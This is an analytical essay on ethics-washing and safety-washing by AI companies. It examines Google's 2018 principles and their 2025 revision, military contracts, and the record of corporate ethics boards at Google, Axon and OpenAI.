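# Ethics-washing, safety-washing and corporate influence on AI ethics research

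## What ethics-washing and capture mean, and how the charge arose

Ethics-washing is the use of the language or institutions of ethics to gain reputation or avoid regulation without a matching change in conduct. Critics now aim the charge mainly at companies that develop artificial intelligence. These companies publish ethical principles, appoint advisory boards, make public commitments about safety and pay for much of the academic research on their technology. They also employ responsible-AI teams, who try to find and reduce harms in their products. Critics say that much of this is branding, and that it gives the companies influence over the people best placed to criticise them. Defenders reply that companies have to start somewhere and that some of the programmes do real good. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, reckoned that most people now know the word.

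### The terms

The term "ethics-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet without mentioning that this saved money on laundry. Seele and Schultz (2022) recount this origin in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* and collect eighteen definitions of the AI version, under names that include machinewashing, bluewashing and ethics theatre. A plain case would be a company that publishes a promise to treat all people fairly and shows it to lawmakers, but gives nobody the authority to stop a product that breaks it. Ethics has then become, in the words of *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

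Safety-washing means presenting work or commitments as reducing AI risk when they do little to reduce it. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) gives the example of a start-up that set out to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the safest route to general intelligence. Scholl suspected the project would make AI more dangerous.

Corporate capture is the process by which a body or research field meant to scrutinise companies comes to serve their interests, with or without intent. A much-cited case is the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the European Union. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, retells the account of one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Four of the 52 members were ethicists, and industry representatives dominated. The group asked Metzinger to draft "red lines" that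 AI applications should never cross, and the industry members had them taken out. The account comes from someone who lost that argument, but the group's make-up is a matter of record.

Decoupling occurs when an organisation's formal structures, such as a policy or an ethics office, are separate from what it does day to day. This can occur without anyone lying. Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers in start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. The engineers knew about the harms and worried about them, but their employers relied on tools and checkboxes to handle ethics, and managers rewarded speed. One engineer thought all the concerns were valid but said, "I think none of them get raised."

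"AI washing" usually refers to false claims about how much AI a company uses. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) defines it as misrepresenting the use of AI to profit from the hype, as when a firm sells ordinary software as "AI-powered". *AI-washing* (2025) extends the term to firms that understate their use of AI to escape criticism. A company can describe its use of AI accurately and still engage in ethics-washing. However, Seele and Schultz list "AI washing" as a synonym for ethics-washing.

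### From the techlash to the frontier

Large technology companies enjoyed considerable public goodwill until about 2016. Then, as Green recounts, commentators blamed false stories on Facebook for Donald Trump's election, and the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. Journalists also found that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. Hostility towards the companies became known as the "techlash", which Oxford Dictionaries and the *Financial Times* both put among their words of the year.

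Many people in industry and universities concluded that engineers lacked ethics and tried to supply it. One analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles included two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018, and another count, in 2019, found 84 sets of guidelines worldwide. Google posted seven principles, Microsoft published a book on "human-centered" AI, and the German software company SAP formed an ethics panel that included a theologian and a bioethicist. In *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, Obradovich, Powers and colleagues cited all three initiatives and warned that some of the industry's campaigns gave an illusion of change that nobody could verify.

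The accusation is nearly as old as the programmes. In 2018 the researcher Ben Wagner described ethics as an escape from regulation. The next spring Google dissolved an outside advisory council little more than a week after announcing it, and Wagner told O'Brien and Lerman (2019), in *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns*, that such efforts were "basically an attempt to pretend like you're doing ethical things". But Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the corporate programmes a positive step whose results were still to come. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to sit on Google's council, did not believe it was for show: "I just don't think Google is that stupid." Opinion hardened after Google broke with the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in a dispute that involved a paper critical of large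 language models. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, had meanwhile warned that people could grow so tired of corporate ethics that they dismiss moral philosophy too.

The argument had mostly been about bias, surveillance and military contracts. From about 2022, a different group of researchers, who feared that very capable AI systems might escape human control, began to make a parallel complaint. In July of that year, Scholl argued for the word "safetywashing" on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, although one reader replied that people in AI ethics had used it in 2018. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) listed tactics to look out for, such as a company picking whichever idea of safety suits it, or talking about safety when it means some other quality that the public likes.

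By 2026 this second complaint had become the more prominent one, and it was directed at the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their systems but had gradually reversed course since 2024. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development.

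The sharpest version of the charge came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' claims that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage after warning the world about it, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. They also point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which says what the company will do if its models become dangerous. The signatories include Metzinger, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than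 1,000 within a week.

The charge has changed since 2019, when critics said that companies talked about ethics to avoid regulation. Amodei has asked the American government to regulate the industry, and the complaint in the statement is that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Both complaints could be right about different companies or different bills. But because the charge can be made against a company whether it resists rules or asks for them, it needs a good deal of evidence about the particular rules.

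### Motive and effect

People mean different things by the accusation. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, defines ethics washing as "feigning ethical consideration", and Seele and Schultz also treat the practice as deliberate. On that reading the charge is about motive, and proving it requires internal documents or testimony from insiders. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former member of an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote in December 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Others in the field replied that Ochigame had reduced a broad movement to a corporate plot. Such testimony can show what some people intended, but a large company contains many people with different intentions.

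Other critics focus on effects, whatever anyone intended. Westerveld's hotels wanted smaller laundry bills, but Scholl guesses that their towel signs still do the environment a little good. Good intentions can also have bad effects. For example, an honest philosopher might join a company's ethics board and get a product or two improved, while legislators, seeing that a respected person is looking into the matter, turn to other business. Scrutiny would then weaken even though everyone had acted in good faith. Bietti argues in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) that even ethics work with real value of its own may "have the effect of freezing popular imagination", so that people stop considering stronger remedies. The technologist Berjon uses "ethicswishing" for a related failure, the belief that good intentions and technical knowledge are enough to make one's work ethical.

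Effects are easier to observe than motives, at least in principle, but safety has no equivalent of the hotel's water meter. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has spread from its older engineering sense to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm. Critics who agree that a company is safety-washing may therefore disagree about what real safety would be, and the company could satisfy some of them without satisfying others. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute faults Anthropic for prioritizing future catastrophes over the harm its chatbot can do today. Many who signed the November statement think those catastrophes matter most and that the company is hastening them.

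The accusers have interests as well. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) reports the views of Uljan Sharka, who runs a competitor. The signatories of the November statement include founders of other AI companies. When the Future of Life Institute ranked the French developer Mistral last on safety, Mistral told Axios that the index penalised companies that release their models openly (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). These interests do not make the charges false, but critics hold that companies' claims need outside support because companies are interested parties, and the same rule applies to the critics' own claims.

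### Three questions

Much of the confusion clears up if one asks about a programme's consequences separately instead of asking whether it is "really" ethics-washing. One can ask whether it changes the company's conduct, whether it lowers outside pressure on the company, and whether it changes what research gets done. The answers can differ, as when a responsible-AI team fixes real defects in a product and thereby persuades lawmakers that no statute is needed. idw's *AI Ethics Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes work by a group of philosophers and computer scientists whose main point is that the answers can also differ between instruments, so weak guidelines do not prove that ethics boards or university research are equally weak.

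To judge whether an ethics programme changed a company's conduct, we need to find a decision the company would otherwise have made differently, such as delaying a launch or refusing a contract, and check whether the restraint lasted. The evidence is stronger if the decision hurt the company's business. The number of principles it publishes or ethicists it employs is very weak evidence. Even when conduct does change, the programme may not be the cause. Google wrote its AI guidelines only after it had given up its work on Project Maven in response to employee protests, so the guidelines could not have caused the withdrawal. Several years later, with the guidelines in place, the company was pursuing new Pentagon contracts. Interviews like those of Vlasceanu and Collins help explain how a programme fails, but measuring how often programmes fail would require comparing companies, or the same company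 before and after it adopts a programme.

Outside pressure comes from legislators, journalists, employees, investors and customers. The suspected effect on this pressure is regulatory pre-emption, in which voluntary action by companies reduces support for binding rules. Researchers can test this on the public by telling some people about a company's ethics programme and others nothing, then asking both groups how much regulation they want. They can also check whether legislators cite voluntary commitments when weakening or dropping a bill. Green quotes an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which speakers at ethics events routinely described ethics as a way to stave off government regulation. This is good evidence that the speakers hoped to avoid regulation, but it doesn't show that they succeeded.

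It may even backfire, as when more than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition against one member of the 2019 council, who in their view did not share the company's professed values. In October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children (Neely, 2026, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims*). No court has yet tested the allegation, but it rests on what the company said about its product, so the attorneys general would have had less basis for a suit if OpenAI had said nothing.

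Corporate influence on research requires a different kind of evidence, because funding can change a field without anyone falsifying a result. One can count the researchers who receive funding or salaries from the companies, compare the topics and conclusions of sponsored and independent work, and follow the same people before and after they receive the money. Critics often compare corporate-funded AI ethics to science funded by the tobacco industry. Green makes the more modest claim that funding lets companies amplify some voices and conversations at the expense of others, even if it never alters what any individual scholar writes. Measuring that effect requires some idea of what the field would have looked like without the money, and independent research is not a neutral baseline. *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (2026) argues that the discipline's own institutions push its members to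 be critical of AI. If so, a difference between sponsored and independent papers could come from bias in either group or both.

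## Published ethics principles

Companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM have published statements of principle with sentences like "AI systems should treat all people fairly". Few people object to that sentence, but it is hard to work out what a company would have to stop doing to follow it.

### How a principle could bind

Suppose a company that has adopted this principle sells software for ranking job applicants. Someone must first turn the principle into a specific duty, such as not releasing any version that wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A named person must be responsible for the duty and have the authority to delay a release. That person needs a test whose result does not depend on the sales team's eagerness to release the product. Failing the test must have a consequence, such as the loss of a manager's bonus or a breach of contract with customers.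 The company must also keep a public, dated record of changes to the rule, because otherwise it can avoid breaking the rule by quietly rewriting it.

Most principles never become duties. Green observes that values as abstract as fairness and respect cannot guide specific actions, and people who agree on such a value soon disagree about how to apply it. The people responsible for applying a principle, if there are any, usually work for the company. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, this responsibility falls to an internal council chaired by the chief operating officer and the vice-president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The chairs are senior enough to stop a project, but they also answer for the company's success. Green reports that ethics bodies inside companies have generally lacked veto power.

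A test is weak if the company only has to believe that it has passed. Penalties are even rarer than strong tests. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that when Google published its principles in 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how the company would be accountable for keeping them. Records of changes tend to depend on outsiders. OpenAI first filed its 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment" and now files it under "Safety" alone. Researchers could establish this because the Internet Archive had kept the old page.

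### What the guidelines cover

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena analysed 84 AI ethics documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The documents agreed mostly on the names of the principles. Green, who summarises the review, notes that interpreting the principles and putting them into practice raised real conflicts. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America, so the "global convergence" did not include those two continents. The review describes the field as it stood before ChatGPT.

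A later review, *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022), examines how 47 guidelines from governments, companies, civil society and international bodies address the fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency of the businesses behind algorithms, rather than of the algorithms themselves. It identifies eleven business themes, including diversity in recruitment, internal review boards and the conditions under which a firm may keep harmful effects secret, but the guidelines focus heavily on the technology. A company could follow a typical guideline when testing its hiring software for bias, but would find little in it about how to market the software, whom to sell it to or how to respond to an employee who objects.

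Attard-Frost and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell as an example of the problem, because guidance about data and models would not have covered it. They wanted auditors to examine business models as well as algorithms. If they are right about this gap in the guidance, most published principles would protect poorly against commercial pressure even if every company followed them.

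### OpenAI's choice of words

What a company publishes besides its principles can show which values it prefers to talk about. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, published in January 2026 by Melissa Wilfley, Mengting Ai and Madelyn Sanfilippo, examines 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. The researchers also searched 180 of OpenAI's research publications and kept 30 that mentioned ethics for closer study. They counted how often 75 concepts appeared each year, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages about ethics.

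OpenAI had published few ethics principles. Only 16 of the 424 articles on its website, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, "ethics" and related words appeared seven times on the website, compared with 386 times for "risk" and 687 for "safe" or "safety". The article with the most mentions announced the appointment of a compliance officer, and used the word because it was in the officer's former job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text.

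By contrast, 31 of the 180 research publications (about 17%) used the vocabulary of ethics. Two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. Wilfley and colleagues infer that academic partners and readers give OpenAI a reason to talk about ethics that the general public does not. This is plausible, but three papers are limited evidence.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found "significant ethics washing", but their evidence is too weak to support this. OpenAI barely used the language of ethics, so it is unlikely to have gained a reputation from it. The counts show that the company preferred a different vocabulary. The researchers argue that this matters because talk of safety favours technical staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects, but they did not measure who gained or lost influence. They also did not compare OpenAI's words with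 its conduct, though they recommend that others do so.

Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, far more than in the years around 2020. Wilfley and colleagues recognized that this was because a "policy" in reinforcement learning is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. The yearly figures are raw totals, so some of the growth in uses of "safety" after 2022 may come from OpenAI publishing more.

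### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google's principles are a better test because for almost seven years they included commitments that the company could break. In June 2018, Google published seven objectives and described them as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. The objectives were typical, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, but below them was a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue".

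Google published the list in response to employee protests over Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees had signed a petition in April 2018 and dozens had resigned. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the whole document, removing the list. The table compares the 2018 text with its successor, Google's *Our AI Principles*.

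| Subject | June 2018 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy weapons, or anything else mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of either | Google will use "appropriate human oversight" and other checks to keep its AI in line with what users want, with social responsibility and with widely accepted principles of both |
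| Other harm | Where there is a material risk, Google will proceed only if it believes the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and with safety constraints | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |

The 2018 text already called for weighing benefits against risks, alongside three flat prohibitions. The 2025 revision removed the prohibitions and kept the weighing. Under the prohibitions, an employee could turn down a contract for a forbidden use without knowing what it was worth. Now the employee can't object until someone has estimated the benefits and risks, and the people who want the contract will have estimates ready.

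Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, gave two main reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and democracies ought to win the global competition for leadership in it. The post set out the new principles without mentioning that Google had removed the prohibitions. A later copy of the old text, Google's *AI Principles*, did allow for changes in a closing line that is not in the original post: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

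While it stood, the list seems to have kept Google from pursuing at least one very large contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, credits the 2018 principles with Google's decision that year to drop a $10 billion bid (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, 2026). If Turner is right about the cause, a refusal on that scale is good evidence of restraint. Ordinary projects were also reviewed, according to a former employee who has since accused Google of breaking the principles. The former employee told The Washington Post that many of their own projects had gone through ethics review and that the process was "robust" (*Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges*, 2026).

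The same witness said that "the opposite was true" for Israel and Gaza. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The principal purpose of cloud computing is not injury, so the list did not clearly forbid the sale, however the customer used it. Google maintained that the work did not involve sensitive military tasks, but The Washington Post reported that Google employees rushed to give the Israeli military greater access to AI tools in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

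The former employee's complaint concerns a smaller episode from July 2024, when someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google's support staff for help getting its Gemini model to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Staff made suggestions and ran some tests. Google says this was ordinary help-desk advice and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The low spending doesn't quite settle the matter, because Google's separate service for tracking objects in video costs 15 cents a minute after a free allowance, so $150 buys analysis of more than 16 hours of footage. But no one has shown what the customer did with the advice, and the complaint includes no specific evidence for its claim of a link to operations in Gaza.

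After dropping the list, Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses. Anthropic had refused similar terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products.

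The old list might not have stopped the deal even if Google had never revised it. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and Google's lawyers could have argued that injuring people was not its principal purpose. After the revision, on 11 February 2026, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially attributed it to a lack of "resourcing", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. If the review was the real reason, people inside the company could still stop a weapons project a year after Google dropped its public promise, and the review process may have mattered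 more than the published text.

### Whether principles are worth having

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) is the best-known case against relying on principles. As Green summarises it, Mittelstadt argues that principles have less effect in computing than in medicine, which has a long-established professional ethics. AI developers have no comparable common aim and no fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put someone else's interests before their own. Computing's professional societies also have little power to punish members who ignore their codes.

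In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Luke Munn calls AI ethics principles meaningless because people dispute what they mean, isolated because the industry largely ignores ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. Munn also thinks the principles do damage by drawing money and people away from more effective work.

Google's history fits Mittelstadt's claim well. The company had an unusually specific duty and a working review process, but it faced no penalty for breaking the duty and could freely change the text, and the duty lasted only until the company wanted something else. Calling the principles "useless" is harder to defend. They led Google to give up a $10 billion bid, and the former employee's accusation of a double standard implies that the company applied the standard most of the time.

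In warning against "ethics bashing", Elettra Bietti defends moral philosophy as a way of questioning any arrangement, including a company's own ethics programme, against critics who have come to treat it as a public-relations technique. This is sometimes taken as a reply to arguments like these, but it addresses a different mistake, and Mittelstadt could accept all of it. Bietti's point is relevant to the test that Google now uses, which requires someone to decide whether the benefits of a military contract substantially outweigh the harms. That means deciding whose safety counts and what risk of killing the wrong person is acceptable. Those are moral questions, and a critic who has given up on ethics will have trouble explaining why the company got the answer wrong.

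Green describes a dispute over who gets to define "ethics". Inside companies the word can mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance, so an executive and a protester may both sincerely say they want an ethical decision. Green's historical example is the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists who were worried about public interference in genetic engineering kept biological warfare off the agenda and recast the problem as a technical one that only they could judge. Green is critical of corporate ethics codes, which have had minimal public benefit in other industries, but still advises critics not to abandon the idea of ethics, because companies would then define it for them.

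If Green is right, published promises should help people hold a company to them, and employees have tried to use them this way. Early in 2026 Turner organised a petition in which more than 250 colleagues asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose an unrestricted Pentagon contract. Dean, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis and DeepMind itself had all signed a pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Google could delete its own list but had no control over this pledge, which an outside organisation had published. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and proposed a review body that Dean would lead.

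Google signed the contract without any of it. Hassabis assured staff that the company's principles had not changed, and Turner answered that a company cannot violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it." Dean left Google in August, but no public evidence connects the departure with the contract.

Google's employees won more in 2018, when they had no AI principles to quote. Many had protested, and their threat to leave was credible, whereas the letter against the 2026 deal had only about a thousand signatures by early May. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened the staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Quoting the old promise can also be risky. A London engineer emailed colleagues about its removal and handed out leaflets against Google's work for Israel, and is now claiming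 unfair dismissal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. Google disputes the account.

Others have cited the promises to explain why they were leaving. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026, told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had joined what she thought of as a "dream company", but that its military contracts had destroyed her confidence that Google was true to the values it professed. Google responded that it checks such contracts against its AI principles, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of interviews by the BBC. This is probably accurate, but under the present wording, one can infer little about what the Pentagon may do from the fact that a contract passed the check.

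Promises have more force when they appear in enforceable documents. Microsoft's terms of service bar customers from using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Microsoft's cloud held phone-call data from large-scale surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. The next month, after an inquiry, Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some of its services. Microsoft began the inquiry only after the newspaper's report, but it then had a specific rule and the means to apply it.

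The former Google employee attempts something similar through securities law, in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The former employee argues that Google misled investors by repeating its AI policies in federal filings and then violating them. The commission does not have to investigate. If it did and the complaint succeeded, breaking an AI principle would carry a penalty, which Google's principles do not include. Companies would then have a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to write promises that are hard to break, as Google's current ones are.

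## Advisory boards and councils

Several companies have delegated some of the work of applying their principles to people outside their management. These people usually sit on an ethics board, which *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Such bodies range from advisory panels that meet twice a year to a trust that elects most of a company's directors.

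In theory, an advisory board can restrain a company because its members don't earn bonuses for product launches and can embarrass managers who ignore them. It can also do nothing except improve the company's image through its members' reputations. The outcome depends a good deal on rules that look like formalities.

### The rules that decide a board's power

A board can object to a planned release, such as a chatbot it would consider unsafe for children, only if it finds out about it. Outside members know only what is public and what the company tells them, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, deliver it late or bury it in long documents. They suggest that members get to know a few trusted employees and compare several sources. A board made up of employees hears more, but senior managers can disband it, and its members risk their careers by objecting.

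The board must also be able to put the chatbot on its agenda. If only the company can call a meeting, members can't respond to an emergency. If the rules require a very large majority or high attendance, the board will tend to do nothing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, has a committee that sets the criteria for choosing cases, so members partly control the agenda.

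Board members have to feel free to oppose a product they discuss, such as a chatbot. A company can appoint the first members itself or have a separate formation committee do it, and Schuett and colleagues think a committee is often advisable. They say a board is more independent if it fills later vacancies itself, because otherwise the company can gradually change the board's direction through new appointments. They would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of how they decided a case.

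A company that funds a board can also threaten to withdraw the money. Meta reduced this risk for its Oversight Board by paying several years of funding into a trust in advance. The board's budget was $20 million a year as of 2023, and its members reportedly earned six-figure sums for part-time work. Advance funding protects the board as a whole, but a member who leaves still gives up that income.

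Finally, the company has to act on the board's objection. A board that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding on the company. Even then, the board cannot physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's, and those powers covered decisions about content. They expected many companies to refuse to give a board powers that strong.

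Advisory boards have to rely on publicity, on employees and shareholders who might support their advice, or on the threat of resignation. Publication matters more for them than for boards with binding authority, because a company can ignore confidential advice with almost no consequences.

A board can score well on most of these points and still be ineffective, for example if its votes are binding but the company chooses its members, or if its members are independent but learn about a product only when it is announced. Schuett and colleagues nevertheless think a board can be a worthwhile extra layer of defence, although they worry that other teams might check risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it. They draw on a handful of examples and do not measure whether better-designed boards prevent more harm.

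### Google's council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council shows how much can go wrong before a board gives any advice. Walker (2019) announced the council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Google had chosen eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the diplomat William Burns, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions, but Walker did not promise that the company would follow the council's advice or explain its reasons for rejecting it.

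Time reported that within a week one person had declined the invitation and staff had petitioned against James. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment".

Schuett and colleagues treat this as a failure in how members were appointed. A formation committee might have foreseen the dispute, but it would still have had to decide what the council was for. If the purpose was to reflect the range of American political opinion, James was a sensible choice as head of the Heritage Foundation. Many employees thought the purpose was to protect people whom the technology might harm, and they objected to her record on transgender rights. No committee could have satisfied both sides. The episode suggests that Google's employees had more power over the company in 2019 than its advisers did, but it is weak evidence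 about advisory boards in general because this one had no time to influence a product.

### Axon's board

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, had a board on AI and policing technology for about three years. The company appointed the first members directly. The board held two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research for the board and drafted its reports, two of which it published. The board could only advise, but Axon had committed to consulting it.

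This board seems to have stopped at least one product. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members wrote that their influence had led Axon to keep facial recognition out of all its products and to withdraw a new software tool for collecting data from social media. Board members naturally like to think their work mattered, and Axon may also have had commercial reasons. But the nine wrote this while denouncing the company, and crediting it with listening did not help their case.

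In the spring of 2022, Axon's advisory board considered a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Police would have used them only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Since Axon was free to go ahead anyway, members also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began work on a public report.

On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and activate them in response to constant AI surveillance. The members had warned Axon against such surveillance for years and had pleaded with the company to hold back. They said it broke its commitment to consult them, and on 6 June the nine resigned. At most eight of them can have voted against the narrower trial, so at least one person who had not opposed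 the trial resigned over the larger plan.

Axon paused the project at about the same time. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that the pause came after the resignations, and quoted the chief executive, Rick Smith, who said the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation". Al-Sibai wrote on the website Futurism that Axon dropped the plan for schools first and the members left anyway.

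Axon could have been reacting to resignations it saw coming, but the sequence means that the pause cannot be treated as a simple response to the members' statement. The company was also facing a public argument about putting armed drones in schools, which would have been fierce even without an ethics board.

Later that year, Axon set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". By September 2023 the company had also bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The purchase did not revive the plan for schools, but it suggests that the resignations had not ended Axon's interest in drones.

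### The Partnership on AI

Some technology companies take advice collectively through the Partnership on AI, a forum where they discuss good practice with academics and campaign groups. When the human rights organisation Access Now joined, it wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped the members would "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". Access Now left in 2020 after about a year.

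Access Now said in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult civil society systematically. The letter also described a disagreement that consultation would not have resolved. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reported that Access Now's leaders did not expect the Partnership to support one.

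The Partnership includes companies that sell the technology, so it was never likely to call for a ban, and that part of the complaint is weak evidence of how well it did its own job. The complaint about consultation is more damaging because consultation is so little to expect. But it is one member's judgement, and changes in corporate attitudes are hard to see from outside.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

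OpenAI introduced a council of eight mental health and technology researchers on 14 October 2025, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. The company kept the final say, writing in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". That document set out regular meetings but did not commit the company to publishing the council's advice.

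OpenAI says the council has had some effect on its products. The company consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first, and their comments changed the tone of the messages that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits the council with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These changes may well be good, but none of them obviously cost OpenAI any business.

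Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X a plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text, and suggested that it would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch but said that adult mode was still coming. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely.

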